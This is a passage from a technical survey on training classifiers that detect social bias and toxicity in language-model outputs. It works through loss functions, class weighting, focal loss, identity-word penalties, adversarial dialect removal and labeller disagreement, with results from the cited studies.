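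This gave texts from very different sources a single labelling scheme, which merging the old labels could not have done. When Raza and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with 500 they had made by hand, GPT-4 scored 94% for accuracy and 85% for consistency (how uniformly it labelled similar texts). Cohen's kappa for agreement on the final bias, toxicity and sentiment labels was 0.67.

The method's weak point is that a review concentrating on uncertain cases may never reach text that GPT-4 mislabels consistently and with high confidence. A detector trained on the labels would learn the mistake, and a test with labels from the same process would count it as correct. Human labellers share prejudices too, but a team can include people with different views, while every label from one model reflects the same training. The 94% figure also doesn't show whether the errors fall evenly across groups.

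### Languages and regions

SBIC, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are all in English, and their labellers lived in North America. Nangia and colleagues warn that CrowS-Pairs covers American biases and leaves out stereotypes that matter elsewhere. A low bias score on it is therefore little evidence of how a model portrays castes in India, for example.

Sentences translated from American datasets still contain American stereotypes, so the French CrowS-Pairs project also collected new stereotypes from French speakers. Labellers can also differ in background from the people who wrote the texts. All three people who labelled the sentences for Tomar and colleagues were Indian, while the sentences came from workers in the United States. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the labels.

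Language models could write or label texts cheaply in languages with little data. But someone who knows the language and local stereotypes still has to check the results, and such people may be scarce for the same reasons the data is.

### How many labels each approach needs

Trained classifiers use the most labels. Tomar and colleagues trained on about 3,600 sentences, Majumdar and colleagues on more than 20,000, and Raza and colleagues on 40,000. Few-shot prompts contain far fewer labelled examples, but Prabhumoye and colleagues chose their 32 from a pool of about 35,000. They later found that a pool of 100 worked nearly as well.

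Zero-shot detectors need labels mainly to check their error rates, and a standard formula gives the number required:

n ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected error rate and m is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. An auditor needs about 320 biased texts to measure a false negative rate of around 30% to within five percentage points. Measuring it separately for each of nine characteristics takes about 2,900 texts, nearly as many as Tomar and colleagues used for training.

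Finding enough biased texts may take longer than labelling them. If 4% of a collection is biased, people would have to read about 8,000 randomly chosen texts to find 320 biased ones. Searching sources where hostile posts are common, as Sap and colleagues did, is much quicker, but a detector that catches crude jokes on Reddit may still miss a chatbot's polite condescension. Another model could label the texts instead of people, but any mistakes it shares with the detector will be counted as correct.

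## Classifiers trained with the standard objective

Researchers usually build a bias detector from labelled texts by fine-tuning a pretrained encoder, often RoBERTa. An encoder is a language model that converts text into vectors instead of continuing it. RoBERTa learned in pretraining to predict hidden words in a large collection of text, so its weights already capture a lot about English. Fine-tuning adapts those weights to judging bias.

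### From a sentence to a probability

Consider again the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two main versions, turns it into a probability of bias in four steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker at the start.
2. The encoder assigns each token a vector and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer updates every vector using the others, so the vector for "standards" comes to reflect that the sentence is about lowering them to hire women.
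3. The start marker's final vector, a list of 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the whole text.
4. An output layer, added for this task, converts the summary vector into a probability.

If h is the summary vector, the output layer computes a score z and then a probability p:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95.

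The output layer starts with random weights, so its first answers are meaningless. Training needs a measure of how wrong they are, and the standard one is cross-entropy:

L = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a biased text and 0 for an unbiased one, so only one of the two terms is nonzero for any text. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the remark about hiring, which is labelled biased. The loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If it also assigns 0.95 to a harmless sentence about a synagogue, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, which is 58 times as large. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the label.

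The training program averages the loss over a small batch of texts, calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect that average, and adjusts all the weights to lower the average. The slope of the loss with respect to z is p − y, which is −0.05 for the confident right answer and 0.95 for the confident wrong one, so the mistake pushes the score 19 times as hard. The program usually goes through the whole dataset a few times. Afterwards, the user picks a threshold for flagging texts, often 0.5.

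None of this is specific to bias. The same code and loss could train a spam filter, given labels for spam.

### Several labels at once

An auditor usually wants to know which group a text targets. Making the classifier choose one category would fail on a text that insults Black women, and about 12% of the biased texts that Majumdar and colleagues assembled target more than one characteristic. The solution is to give each characteristic its own output, with its own weights. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the loss is the average over the outputs. With invented probabilities for the text about Black women:

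| Output | Label | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Race | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Religion | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Most of the average loss of 0.38 comes from race, so training will change the model most there. At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier would report gender bias but miss the racial bias.

Majumdar and colleagues attached nine outputs in this way and counted a text as unbiased if none of them flagged it. They trained each model both with a loss that includes weights for rarer kinds of text and with every weight set to 1, which gives ordinary cross-entropy. With the ordinary loss, RoBERTa-base reached an F1 of 0.91 for telling biased from unbiased texts, while flagging every text would score about 0.85. It missed 8% of the biased texts and wrongly flagged 30% of the unbiased ones. A larger encoder, DeBERTa-v2-XL, missed about as many biased texts but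 wrongly flagged only 20% of the unbiased ones.

These results are evidence against the claim that a detector needs a custom training objective. But a false positive rate of 20% or 30% is still too high for many uses, and RoBERTa-base's miss rates differed by up to 49 percentage points between characteristics. Changing the objective is one way to try to reduce such errors.

### The regard classifier

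*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang et al., 2019) introduced a classifier built specifically to audit language models. It measures regard, which is how positively or negatively a text makes a group look. This differs from sentiment, the overall tone of the language. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for a member of some group, has positive sentiment but negative regard. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is the reverse.

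To get training texts, Sheng and colleagues had language models continue openings such as "The woman worked as". Each opening combined one of six groups (women, men, and Black, White, gay and straight people) with one of ten phrases, half about occupations and half about how others see a person. They selected 360 continuations, replaced the name of the group with "XYZ", and had three people label each text. At least two of the three agreed on positive, neutral or negative for 302 texts, of which 212 were used for training, 60 for tuning and 30 for testing.

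Each text gets exactly one of the three labels, so the usual set-up makes the three probabilities add up to 1. Cross-entropy is then −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. BERT, fine-tuned with mostly default settings, got just under 80% of the test texts right, over 20 percentage points more than any alternative. The experiment shows that a few hundred labels can be enough to train a useful classifier, but with only 30 test texts, the margin of error is about 15 points.

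Sheng and colleagues masked the group names to keep them from influencing the labellers. Masking also stops the classifier from using the names. For example, "The Black man worked as a pimp" and "The White man worked as a pimp" become the same sentence, so they get the same score. Pronouns such as "her" can remain, however, and still reveal gender.

Sheng and colleagues compared groups because one negative score is not evidence of bias. They scored 500 GPT-2 continuations for each group in each context. In both contexts, Black people got more negative portrayals than White people, and gay people got more than straight people. Women fared worse than men in the texts about occupations but better in the other context.

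The classifier is still available. In December 2020 the team added a version trained on about 1,700 texts to its code repository, *nlg-bias* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019). This version was 84% accurate on a new test set. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also hosts a *BERT Regard classification model* trained on 1,700 texts. The original training texts were at most one sentence long and came from models that are now very old, so anyone using the classifier on a modern chatbot's answers should first check it on a labelled sample of those answers.

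### Toxicity scorers

Perspective API, an online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores texts for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service also scores severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. It was free and fast, and many researchers adopted it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

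Toxicity and bias are different, since a personal insult can be toxic without targeting a social group, and a stereotype can be worded politely, as in "Women are happier at home than in management." An audit based on toxicity scores would therefore count some unbiased outputs as biased and miss many biased ones. The identity attack score comes closer to measuring bias, and some researchers use it as a stand-in for hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues point out that others use the general toxicity score to study hate speech or language model safety without mentioning the mismatch.

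The service grew out of a project with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and its training data eventually included 38 million records. Jigsaw published part of its labelling instructions but did not disclose who the labellers were or where all the texts came from. Under these instructions, labellers could mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, while the public definition requires both.

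Jigsaw adjusted the toxicity scores using a collection that was half toxic, a far higher share than in most real collections. So a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would find a comment toxic.

Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the classifier without announcing it, so an audit's results could change even if the audited model stayed the same. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

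Jigsaw will run Perspective API only until December 31, 2026, and stopped taking new usage requests in February, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new tools with it after it closes, but not score new texts. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it largely shares Perspective's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the model behind it can change while keeping the same name, which was one of the problems with Perspective.

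### Guard models

Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma screen the inputs and outputs of chat systems. They are language models that generate text, so they don't need a new output layer to act as classifiers. Fine-tuning can train such a model to output a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", after a text. The standard loss is again cross-entropy, here −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

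Guard models combine training with prompting. They are trained to judge safety, but the user can put a policy in the prompt that describes what to flag. Hartmann and colleagues see this as an advantage because what counts as a violation is no longer fixed inside the model, but they warn that people track changes to prompts no better than they tracked changes to models.

A guard model given a policy on bias can still miss many biased texts. Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 their policy on social bias, along with ten labelled examples for each text. It missed about a third of the hostile posts from SBIC and two-thirds of the stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs. These shares can be calculated from the published F1 scores because all the texts taken from the two datasets are biased. The model caught none of the biased sentences from BEC-Pro, a dataset that links gender to occupations. An audit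 by Llama Guard could therefore greatly understate the bias of a chatbot that rarely uses open abuse but often repeats stereotypes.

The weights of both guard models are public, so an auditor who saves a copy can keep using it even if the developer withdraws the model. This was never possible with Perspective.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Cross-entropy rewards a classifier for using any feature that helps predict the labels in its training data, whether or not that feature has to do with bias. Features unrelated to bias will still help on a test set from the same source, so the classifier will score well there, but they may fail on text from other sources.

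The names of groups are the best-known shortcut, and SBIC is not the only dataset that invites it. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) describes a dataset of online comments in which 9.6% of all comments were toxic, but 57.4% of those containing the word "gay" were. Suppose a classifier could only see whether a comment contained that word. Its average loss on the comments that did would be:

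−[0.574 × ln p + 0.426 × ln(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p = 0.574. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag all 868 of these comments, including about 370 harmless ones. A real encoder also processes the surrounding words, but the shortcut still lowers its loss when those words are hard to interpret. *SS-BERT* (2021) found that BERT gave too much attention to identity words and neglected their context. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

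Topic and style can act as shortcuts too. King, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HEARTS*, tested how well stereotype detectors transfer between three collections. The largest has 51,867 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. For the other two, the researchers filtered existing datasets about LGBTQ+ people and nationalities, then had GPT-4 write a stereotypical, a neutral and an unrelated version of each sentence. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on 80% of each collection and tested it on the remaining 20% of all three. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for stereotypes and the F1 for everything else:

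| Trained on | Tested on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs | Tested on LGBTQ+ | Tested on nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LGBTQ+ | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Nationality | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ+ sentences scored nearly perfectly on its own test set but only 0.60 on the sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The score of a much simpler model, which used only the words in a sentence and not their order, dropped even more, from 0.96 to 0.50. Individual words must have been enough to predict most of the LGBTQ+ labels, perhaps because GPT-4 used different vocabulary for each kind of sentence.

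Differences in the sizes of the collections probably explain part of the pattern. The LGBTQ+ collection has only about 3,300 sentences, and the classifier trained on the largest collection transferred best. Training on all three collections gave good scores on all of them, but none of those tests was out-of-domain.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, tested the combined detector on a new dataset. Its macro-F1 was 0.63, down from the 0.81 King and colleagues measured on their own test set, and it labelled "Humans eat food" a stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya's own model scored 0.95, but they acknowledge that training it on matching data gave it an advantage. They also define stereotypes more narrowly than King and colleagues do, which may explain some of the detector's apparent errors,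 though not its label for "Humans eat food".

Developers can remove some shortcuts by changing the data and keeping the ordinary loss. They can mask group names, as Sheng and colleagues did, or add harmless texts that mention the affected groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that adding such texts reduced the bias of a toxicity classifier, especially on short comments, where the imbalance had been largest. But it didn't help with comments mentioning Black or Asian people, for whom the developers had added no texts. When suitable texts are hard to find, developers can instead add a term to the training objective that penalizes relying on identity words.

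## When and why the training objective is changed

Researchers training bias detectors change the cross-entropy loss to address failures of ordinary training. They may add a penalty on identity words, give rare labels more weight, score each word separately, train on labellers' individual votes, or add a second task. In many cases, better data or a different threshold would fix the same failure without changing the loss.

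### Rare labels

Only 9.6% of the posts in SBIC's test set are lewd, according to Prabhumoye and colleagues. A classifier that always answered "no" would find none of them but still be right 90.4% of the time. Cross-entropy penalises that strategy heavily if the classifier is certain of its answers, but much less if it gives doubtful posts a low probability of being lewd. If one in five posts with a certain kind of wording is lewd, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives each of these posts a probability of 0.2, and at a threshold of 0.5 it will flag none of them.

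Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss on positive texts by a number a:

L = −[a × y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Developers often weight a label's examples in the training loss according to how rare the label is. SBIC's test set has about nine other posts for every lewd one, so multiplying the loss on each lewd post by 9 makes lewd and other posts count about equally. Repeating each lewd training post until it appears nine times would give the same total loss as this weighting.

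To see what the weight does, take a set of texts of which a share p are positive. A classifier that has learned this share will give the texts a probability of p, which makes it calibrated. If a classifier trained with the weighted loss gives them a probability of q instead, its average loss on them is:

−[a × p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

This is lowest where its slope with respect to q is zero, which happens when a × p / q equals (1 − p) / (1 − q). Solving for q gives:

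q = a × p / (a × p + 1 − p)

The weight raises the probabilities but leaves the texts in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. The new probability exceeds 0.5 when a × p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is greater than 1 / (1 + a).

With a = 9 and p = 0.2, q is 1.8 / 2.6, or about 0.69, so the weighted classifier flags these texts at the usual threshold of 0.5. The ordinary classifier would flag the same texts if its threshold were lowered to 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Lowering the threshold requires no retraining and keeps the probabilities meaningful, whereas an auditor who averaged the weighted scores to estimate prevalence would get 69% for a set of texts of which 20% are lewd.

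Weighting the loss and moving the threshold are equivalent only if both classifiers have learned the true probabilities. A network trained on few positive examples may not have learned them, and the weight can then affect which features it learns as well as its decision boundary. A fair experiment would tune the threshold for both classifiers, because comparing them at 0.5 credits the weight with an improvement that moving the threshold might have achieved.

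Trained detectors don't always do badly on rare labels. Sap and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which wrote out its labels token by token, had an F1 of 0.81 on lewd posts. Imbalance is also a problem for prompting, although there is no loss to adjust. When Prabhumoye and colleagues gave their largest model 32 randomly chosen examples, few of which would have been lewd, its AUC on lewd posts was 0.52, barely better than guessing. With 16 lewd examples and 16 others, its AUC was 0.73.

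Focal loss is a more elaborate remedy, which *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced for finding objects in images, where nearly all candidate regions are background. If r is the probability the model gives the correct label, the loss is:

L = −α × (1 − r)^γ × ln r

The class weight is α for positive examples and 1 − α for negative ones, so α = 0.9 corresponds to a = 9. The factor (1 − r)^γ shrinks the loss on examples the model already gets right, and setting γ to 0 removes it. With γ = 2, which worked best in the original experiments, an easy example with r = 0.95 keeps only 0.25% of its ordinary loss, while a badly wrong one with r = 0.05 keeps 90%. The wrong example's loss is then about 21,000 times the easy one's, compared with 58 times under plain cross-entropy. This prevents the combined loss from thousands of easy negatives from outweighing the loss from a few difficult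 positives.

In theory, only α in focal loss shifts the cutoff between flagged and unflagged texts. If the model fits the data perfectly, a predicted probability of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 1 − α, whatever the value of γ. Any benefit from γ must therefore come from helping the model learn better.

### Marking the biased words

Bias labels are rarest when a detector marks individual words, because most words in even a biased sentence are neutral. Powers, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in NLP*, built GUS-Net, a detector of this kind. In "All teenagers are lazy", it should mark "teenagers" as a generalisation and "lazy" as unfair. Marking words shows a reader where the bias is, which a single score for the sentence can't do.

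A sentence classifier uses only the start marker's final vector, but GUS-Net uses the final vector of every token. It has six outputs per token, two each for generalisations, unfair descriptions and stereotypes. In each pair, one output marks the beginning of a phrase and the other marks its continuation. A token can belong to several phrases at once. The loss is an average over all tokens and outputs, so ordinary cross-entropy would work without modification. The task requires a different kind of label, which someone has to supply for every word.

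Powers and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write 3,739 statements and questions about various groups. GPT-4o suggested tags, and five people with postgraduate training checked and corrected them. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT with focal loss (α = 0.65, γ = 2) to make GUS-Net, and compared it with a version trained on plain cross-entropy. The table gives F1 by label. Its breakdown for plain cross-entropy is taken from the results for NBIAS, an earlier word-level method, whose overall figures are identical to those of GUS-Net without focal loss.

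| Label | Plain cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Unfairness | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Stereotype | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Nearly all the improvement from focal loss is in unfairness, which Powers and colleagues describe as a rare label. The model found 11% of the unfair words with plain cross-entropy and 49% with focal loss. Across all labels, recall rose from 0.63 to 0.77 while precision fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Lowering a decision threshold produces the same pattern, so some of the gain might have been possible without focal loss.

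Average F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 when focal loss's γ was varied from 0.5 to 4, but fell to 0.42 when α was set to 0.1. In theory, α = 0.1 is equivalent to flagging a word only when its probability exceeds 0.9. Powers and colleagues say they tuned their thresholds on validation data, but if they had retuned them for every α, the scores should have varied much less. The experiment therefore shows that focal loss was useful in this set-up, but not that it beats plain cross-entropy with well-chosen thresholds.

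The data had a much larger effect than the loss. When the researchers trained the same model on relabelled news sentences, F1 on the original test set fell to 0.05. They also tested transfer in the other direction by running GUS-Net on news sentences in which experts had marked the biased words. The share of words it tagged correlated at 0.42 with the share the experts marked, which is some evidence of transfer but weak support for relying on individual tags. *LLM BiasScope* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing language models, uses GUS-Net to identify types of bias in their outputs. GUS-Net's F1 of 0.80 comes from sentences that Mistral wrote on request, so it may not hold for a chatbot's answers.

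Prompting was a poor substitute in these tests, partly because of the output format. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had to produce exactly one set of tags per token. With five examples in the prompt, it did so for only 169 of 374 sentences, and its F1 on those was 0.37. A prompt could instead ask for the biased phrases and an explanation. When Powers and colleagues dropped the tagging format, one of their fine-tuned models correctly flagged "He's really articulate for someone from that neighborhood". They didn't measure accuracy in this format, and newer models are far stronger, so the results are weak evidence of how well prompting could work now.

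### Identity words and dialect as shortcuts

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it flag more texts of every kind. Raising the threshold would make it flag fewer harmless mentions of "Muslim", but it would also miss more hateful posts. Neither change can help it distinguish a harmless mention from one that is part of an insult.

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues measured how often toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences with words such as "gay", and balanced the training data to reduce these errors. In later work, balancing the data didn't help groups for whom the developers had added no texts.

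Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, changed the loss instead. Their method measures how much an identity word contributes to the classifier's score and penalises large contributions:

1. The program masks the identity word and records how much the score for "hate" changes.
2. It replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model and repeats the measurement.
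3. The average change, φ(w), is the importance of word w by itself, apart from its usual company.
4. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the importance of every identity word in the text:

L = cross-entropy + α × Σ φ(w)²

Suppose that masking "Muslim" lowers the score by 1.5 on average. With α = 1, the penalty is 2.25, far more than the ordinary loss on most texts, so training will quickly reduce the word's influence. Because the neighbouring words vary in step 2, the classifier can still learn that a particular combination of words is hateful.

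Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and chose 25 identity words. To count false positives, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those words and assumed that none of the articles were hateful. They also tried two simpler methods. One deletes the identity words from all texts, and the other applies the penalty without step 2. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiment:

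| Method | F1 on Gab, original | News articles flagged, original | F1 on Gab, repeat | News articles flagged, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.68 | 22% | 0.60 | 30% |
| Identity words deleted | 0.63 | 10% | 0.58 | 16% |
| Penalty without step 2 | 0.64 | 11% | 0.56 | 10% |
| Full penalty, α = 0.1 | 0.70 | 17% | 0.64 | 25% |
| Full penalty, α = 1 | 0.67 | 10% | not run | not run |

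In the original experiment, the full penalty with α = 1 cut false positives on news by more than half, with almost no loss of accuracy on Gab. Deleting the words reduced false positives just as much but lowered F1 more, because a classifier that never receives the word "Jews" will miss some attacks on Jews. The repeat experiment supports the penalty less clearly. The weaker version again had the best F1 but reduced false positives only slightly, and both simpler methods reduced them more. Purohit and colleagues didn't run the stronger version on Gab. When they ran it on posts from Stormfront, the classifier flagged 9% of news articles, compared with 8% under the ordinary loss. Results also varied by several percentage points between runs of the same method.

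The full penalty also slows training. In the original experiment, each pass through the Gab data took 19 minutes, compared with 5 for the ordinary loss.

A list of words doesn't help when a classifier's shortcut is a whole way of writing, such as a dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard American English, partly because labellers mark harmless tweets in the dialect as abusive. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to stop a classifier from using dialect by training it against an adversary.

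The adversary is a second classifier that tries to identify the dialect from the encoder's summary of a tweet. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the adversary learns to recognise the dialect. In the other, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and the abuse classifier minimise:

L = α × (loss on abuse) + (1 − α) × (loss of the adversary's answer against 0.5)

The second term is smallest when the adversary outputs a probability of 0.5, which means it can't predict the dialect from the summary. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so 95% of the weight was on hiding the dialect. A much larger α led to overfitting, and with α near zero the classifier couldn't detect abuse.

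With a training set of about 100,000 tweets, the method lowered the share of harmless African American English tweets flagged as abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by about one percentage point, while F1 rose slightly. But with another set of about 25,000 tweets, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Labellers had marked 97% of that dataset's African American English tweets as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones in the test set. The classifier therefore had almost no examples of harmless tweets in the dialect to learn from, and changing the loss didn't make up for that.

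Xia and colleagues also found that the adversary could still identify the dialect better than chance after training, and that trying to lower its accuracy further made abuse detection much worse. Their encoder was an older and smaller type of network than BERT, so a modern encoder might behave differently.

Neither study compared its changed loss with adding harmless texts to the same training set. That comparison matters most to developers, because adding texts can also correct bad labels. A penalty is reasonable for developers who can't collect more data, as long as their existing labels are mostly right.

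### Disagreement between labellers

When labels record only the majority vote, ordinary training pushes a classifier to be as certain about a comment that two of three people called sexist as about one that all three called sexist.

Such disagreement is common in data on sexism. In EXIST, a series of shared tasks (competitions in which teams build systems for the same data), six people label each text. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that individual labellers of English tweets in the 2024 data called between 10.5% and 93.0% of their tweets sexist. Each group of six labelled a different set of about 57 tweets, so some of this spread may come from differences between the tweets. For the 2025 memes, *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.28 on whether a meme was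 sexist.

**Soft labels.** One solution is to train on the share of votes instead of the majority. If two of three people said yes, y is 2/3 and the loss becomes:

L = −[2/3 × ln p + 1/3 × ln(1 − p)]

This loss is lowest at p = 2/3. It is ordinary cross-entropy with a fraction as the target instead of 0 or 1. A developer could get the same result by putting the comment in the training data three times, twice labelled "sexist" and once "not sexist". Many papers use Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it differs from cross-entropy by an amount that depends only on the votes, so it trains the model in the same way.

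In *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila, 2026), the task was to decide whether a meme was not sexist, directly sexist, or a judgement on sexism. The team trained a multilingual relative of RoBERTa on the memes' text with a mixture of the two kinds of label:

L = 0.7 × KL on the votes + 0.3 × weighted cross-entropy on the majority label

They also tried each part alone. The first score in the table measures the fit to the distribution of votes, and higher is better:

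| Loss | Fit to votes | Macro-F1 on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy only | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| KL only | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Each loss did best on the kind of answer it was designed to produce, and the mixture did well on both. But besides using different labels, the cross-entropy part gives extra weight to the rarest class and ignores the 21% of memes that had no majority label. Either could account for some of the difference in results. Munisamy and colleagues also used a single split of the data.

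A team's rank can depend heavily on how its answers are scored. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that the team ranked first on majority labels in EXIST 2023 ranked 14th to 16th when the organisers compared answers with the distribution of votes.

**One output per labeller.** Soft labels preserve the amount of disagreement but not who disagreed. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave BERT a separate output for each labeller, all using the same encoder. The loss for a text adds up the cross-entropy for the people who labelled it:

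L = Σ cross-entropy(label from person j, prediction for person j)

The program takes a majority vote over the predictions. On 27,665 Gab posts with 18 labellers, this raised F1 for majority labels from 57.3 to 59.5 out of 100, and training took only about 9% longer. Precision rose by about ten points while recall fell by nine, so a higher threshold on the ordinary classifier might have achieved some of the same gain. Training a separate model for each labeller gave a lower F1, 53.5, because some labellers had labelled too few posts.

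The method beat ordinary training on two of six emotions in Reddit posts, or on four of six after the researchers removed people with few labels. Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

The more distinctive benefit is that the predicted votes can flag doubtful cases. On Gab, their variance averaged 0.170 when the classifier was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. A platform could send posts with divided predictions to a human reviewer. However, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that a single-output model trained directly to predict disagreement identified disputed posts about as well, with a correlation of 0.47 between predicted and actual disagreement.

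*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups labellers who tend to agree and predicts each group's answers. It reports better results across several subjective tasks than using majority labels or training one model per labeller. Grouping also helps with the shortage of labels from each person.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority labels, soft labels and one output per labeller on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect had judged each comment. The two methods that used disagreement had about the same macro-F1 as majority labels. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the labellers' views on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither method reliably identified which comments were disputed. These results are less encouraging than the Gab result, perhaps because three votes per comment give a very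 rough measure of disagreement.

**Predicting people's answers without a special loss.** *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries of 15 teams to the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a series of shared tasks. Teams could predict the distribution of labels, each person's answers, or both. The 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference. None of these is bias detection, but the methods would carry over to it.

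The overall winner fine-tuned a language model and then put a labeller's earlier answers into the prompt. The second-place team also used prompts, with ten examples from each person. The third-place system was based on BERT and treats each pair of a text and a labeller as a separate training example. An ordinary classifier can learn from such pairs with plain cross-entropy because the labeller is part of the input.

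On the irony dataset, scores depended on the absolute difference between predicted and actual shares of votes. One team trained its model to minimise that difference directly and tied for first place. The team also trained several models and added translated and reworded texts, so the result may not be due to the custom loss alone.

Predicting individual labellers' answers remained difficult. On the irony data, the winning system got 28.9% of these answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. All the labellers in the test data also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues point out that the results don't show whether the systems could predict a new labeller's answers.

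These methods offer little improvement over majority labels for an auditor who needs a count of biased outputs. They are more useful for reporting how much people would disagree about a model's outputs, or how the count would differ between groups of readers.

### Learning a related task at the same time

A detector with only a few thousand labels for bias may miss patterns that another set of labels would reveal. Tomar and colleagues had labels for both bias and stereotyping on the same sentences, and tested whether learning to detect stereotypes makes a model better at detecting bias. In their main method, the two tasks share an encoder but have separate output layers, and training reduces the loss on both:

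L = cross-entropy for bias + cross-entropy for stereotypes

When a model is trained jointly to detect bias and stereotypes, errors on either task change the shared weights. Joint training improved macro-F1 for bias in five of the six models tested, with RoBERTa-large rising from 0.741 to 0.774. For example, the ordinary detector labelled "Blacks don't get into nature very much" stereotypical but unbiased, while the jointly trained one labelled it both stereotypical and biased. Stereotype detection got slightly worse in RoBERTa-large, falling from 0.896 to 0.891.

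The researchers also tried training without a second loss, by merging the labels into four classes (neither, bias only, stereotype only, and both) and training an ordinary classifier to choose among them. RoBERTa-large scored 0.747 for bias, well below its score with two output layers, but BERT and ALBERT scored 0.752 and 0.742, about the same as with two output layers. Relabelling the data achieved most of the benefit of joint training in two of these three encoders.

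Training on two tasks could help even if they had little in common, since the second one brings extra practice and sometimes extra text. To check this, Tomar and colleagues took bias labels from another dataset, ToxicBias, and paired them with either stereotypes from StereoSet or sentiment labels for film reviews. The figures are macro-F1 for bias:

| Model | Bias alone | With sentiment | With stereotypes |
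|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| BERT-large | 0.581 | 0.622 | 0.641 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 0.554 | 0.596 | 0.610 |

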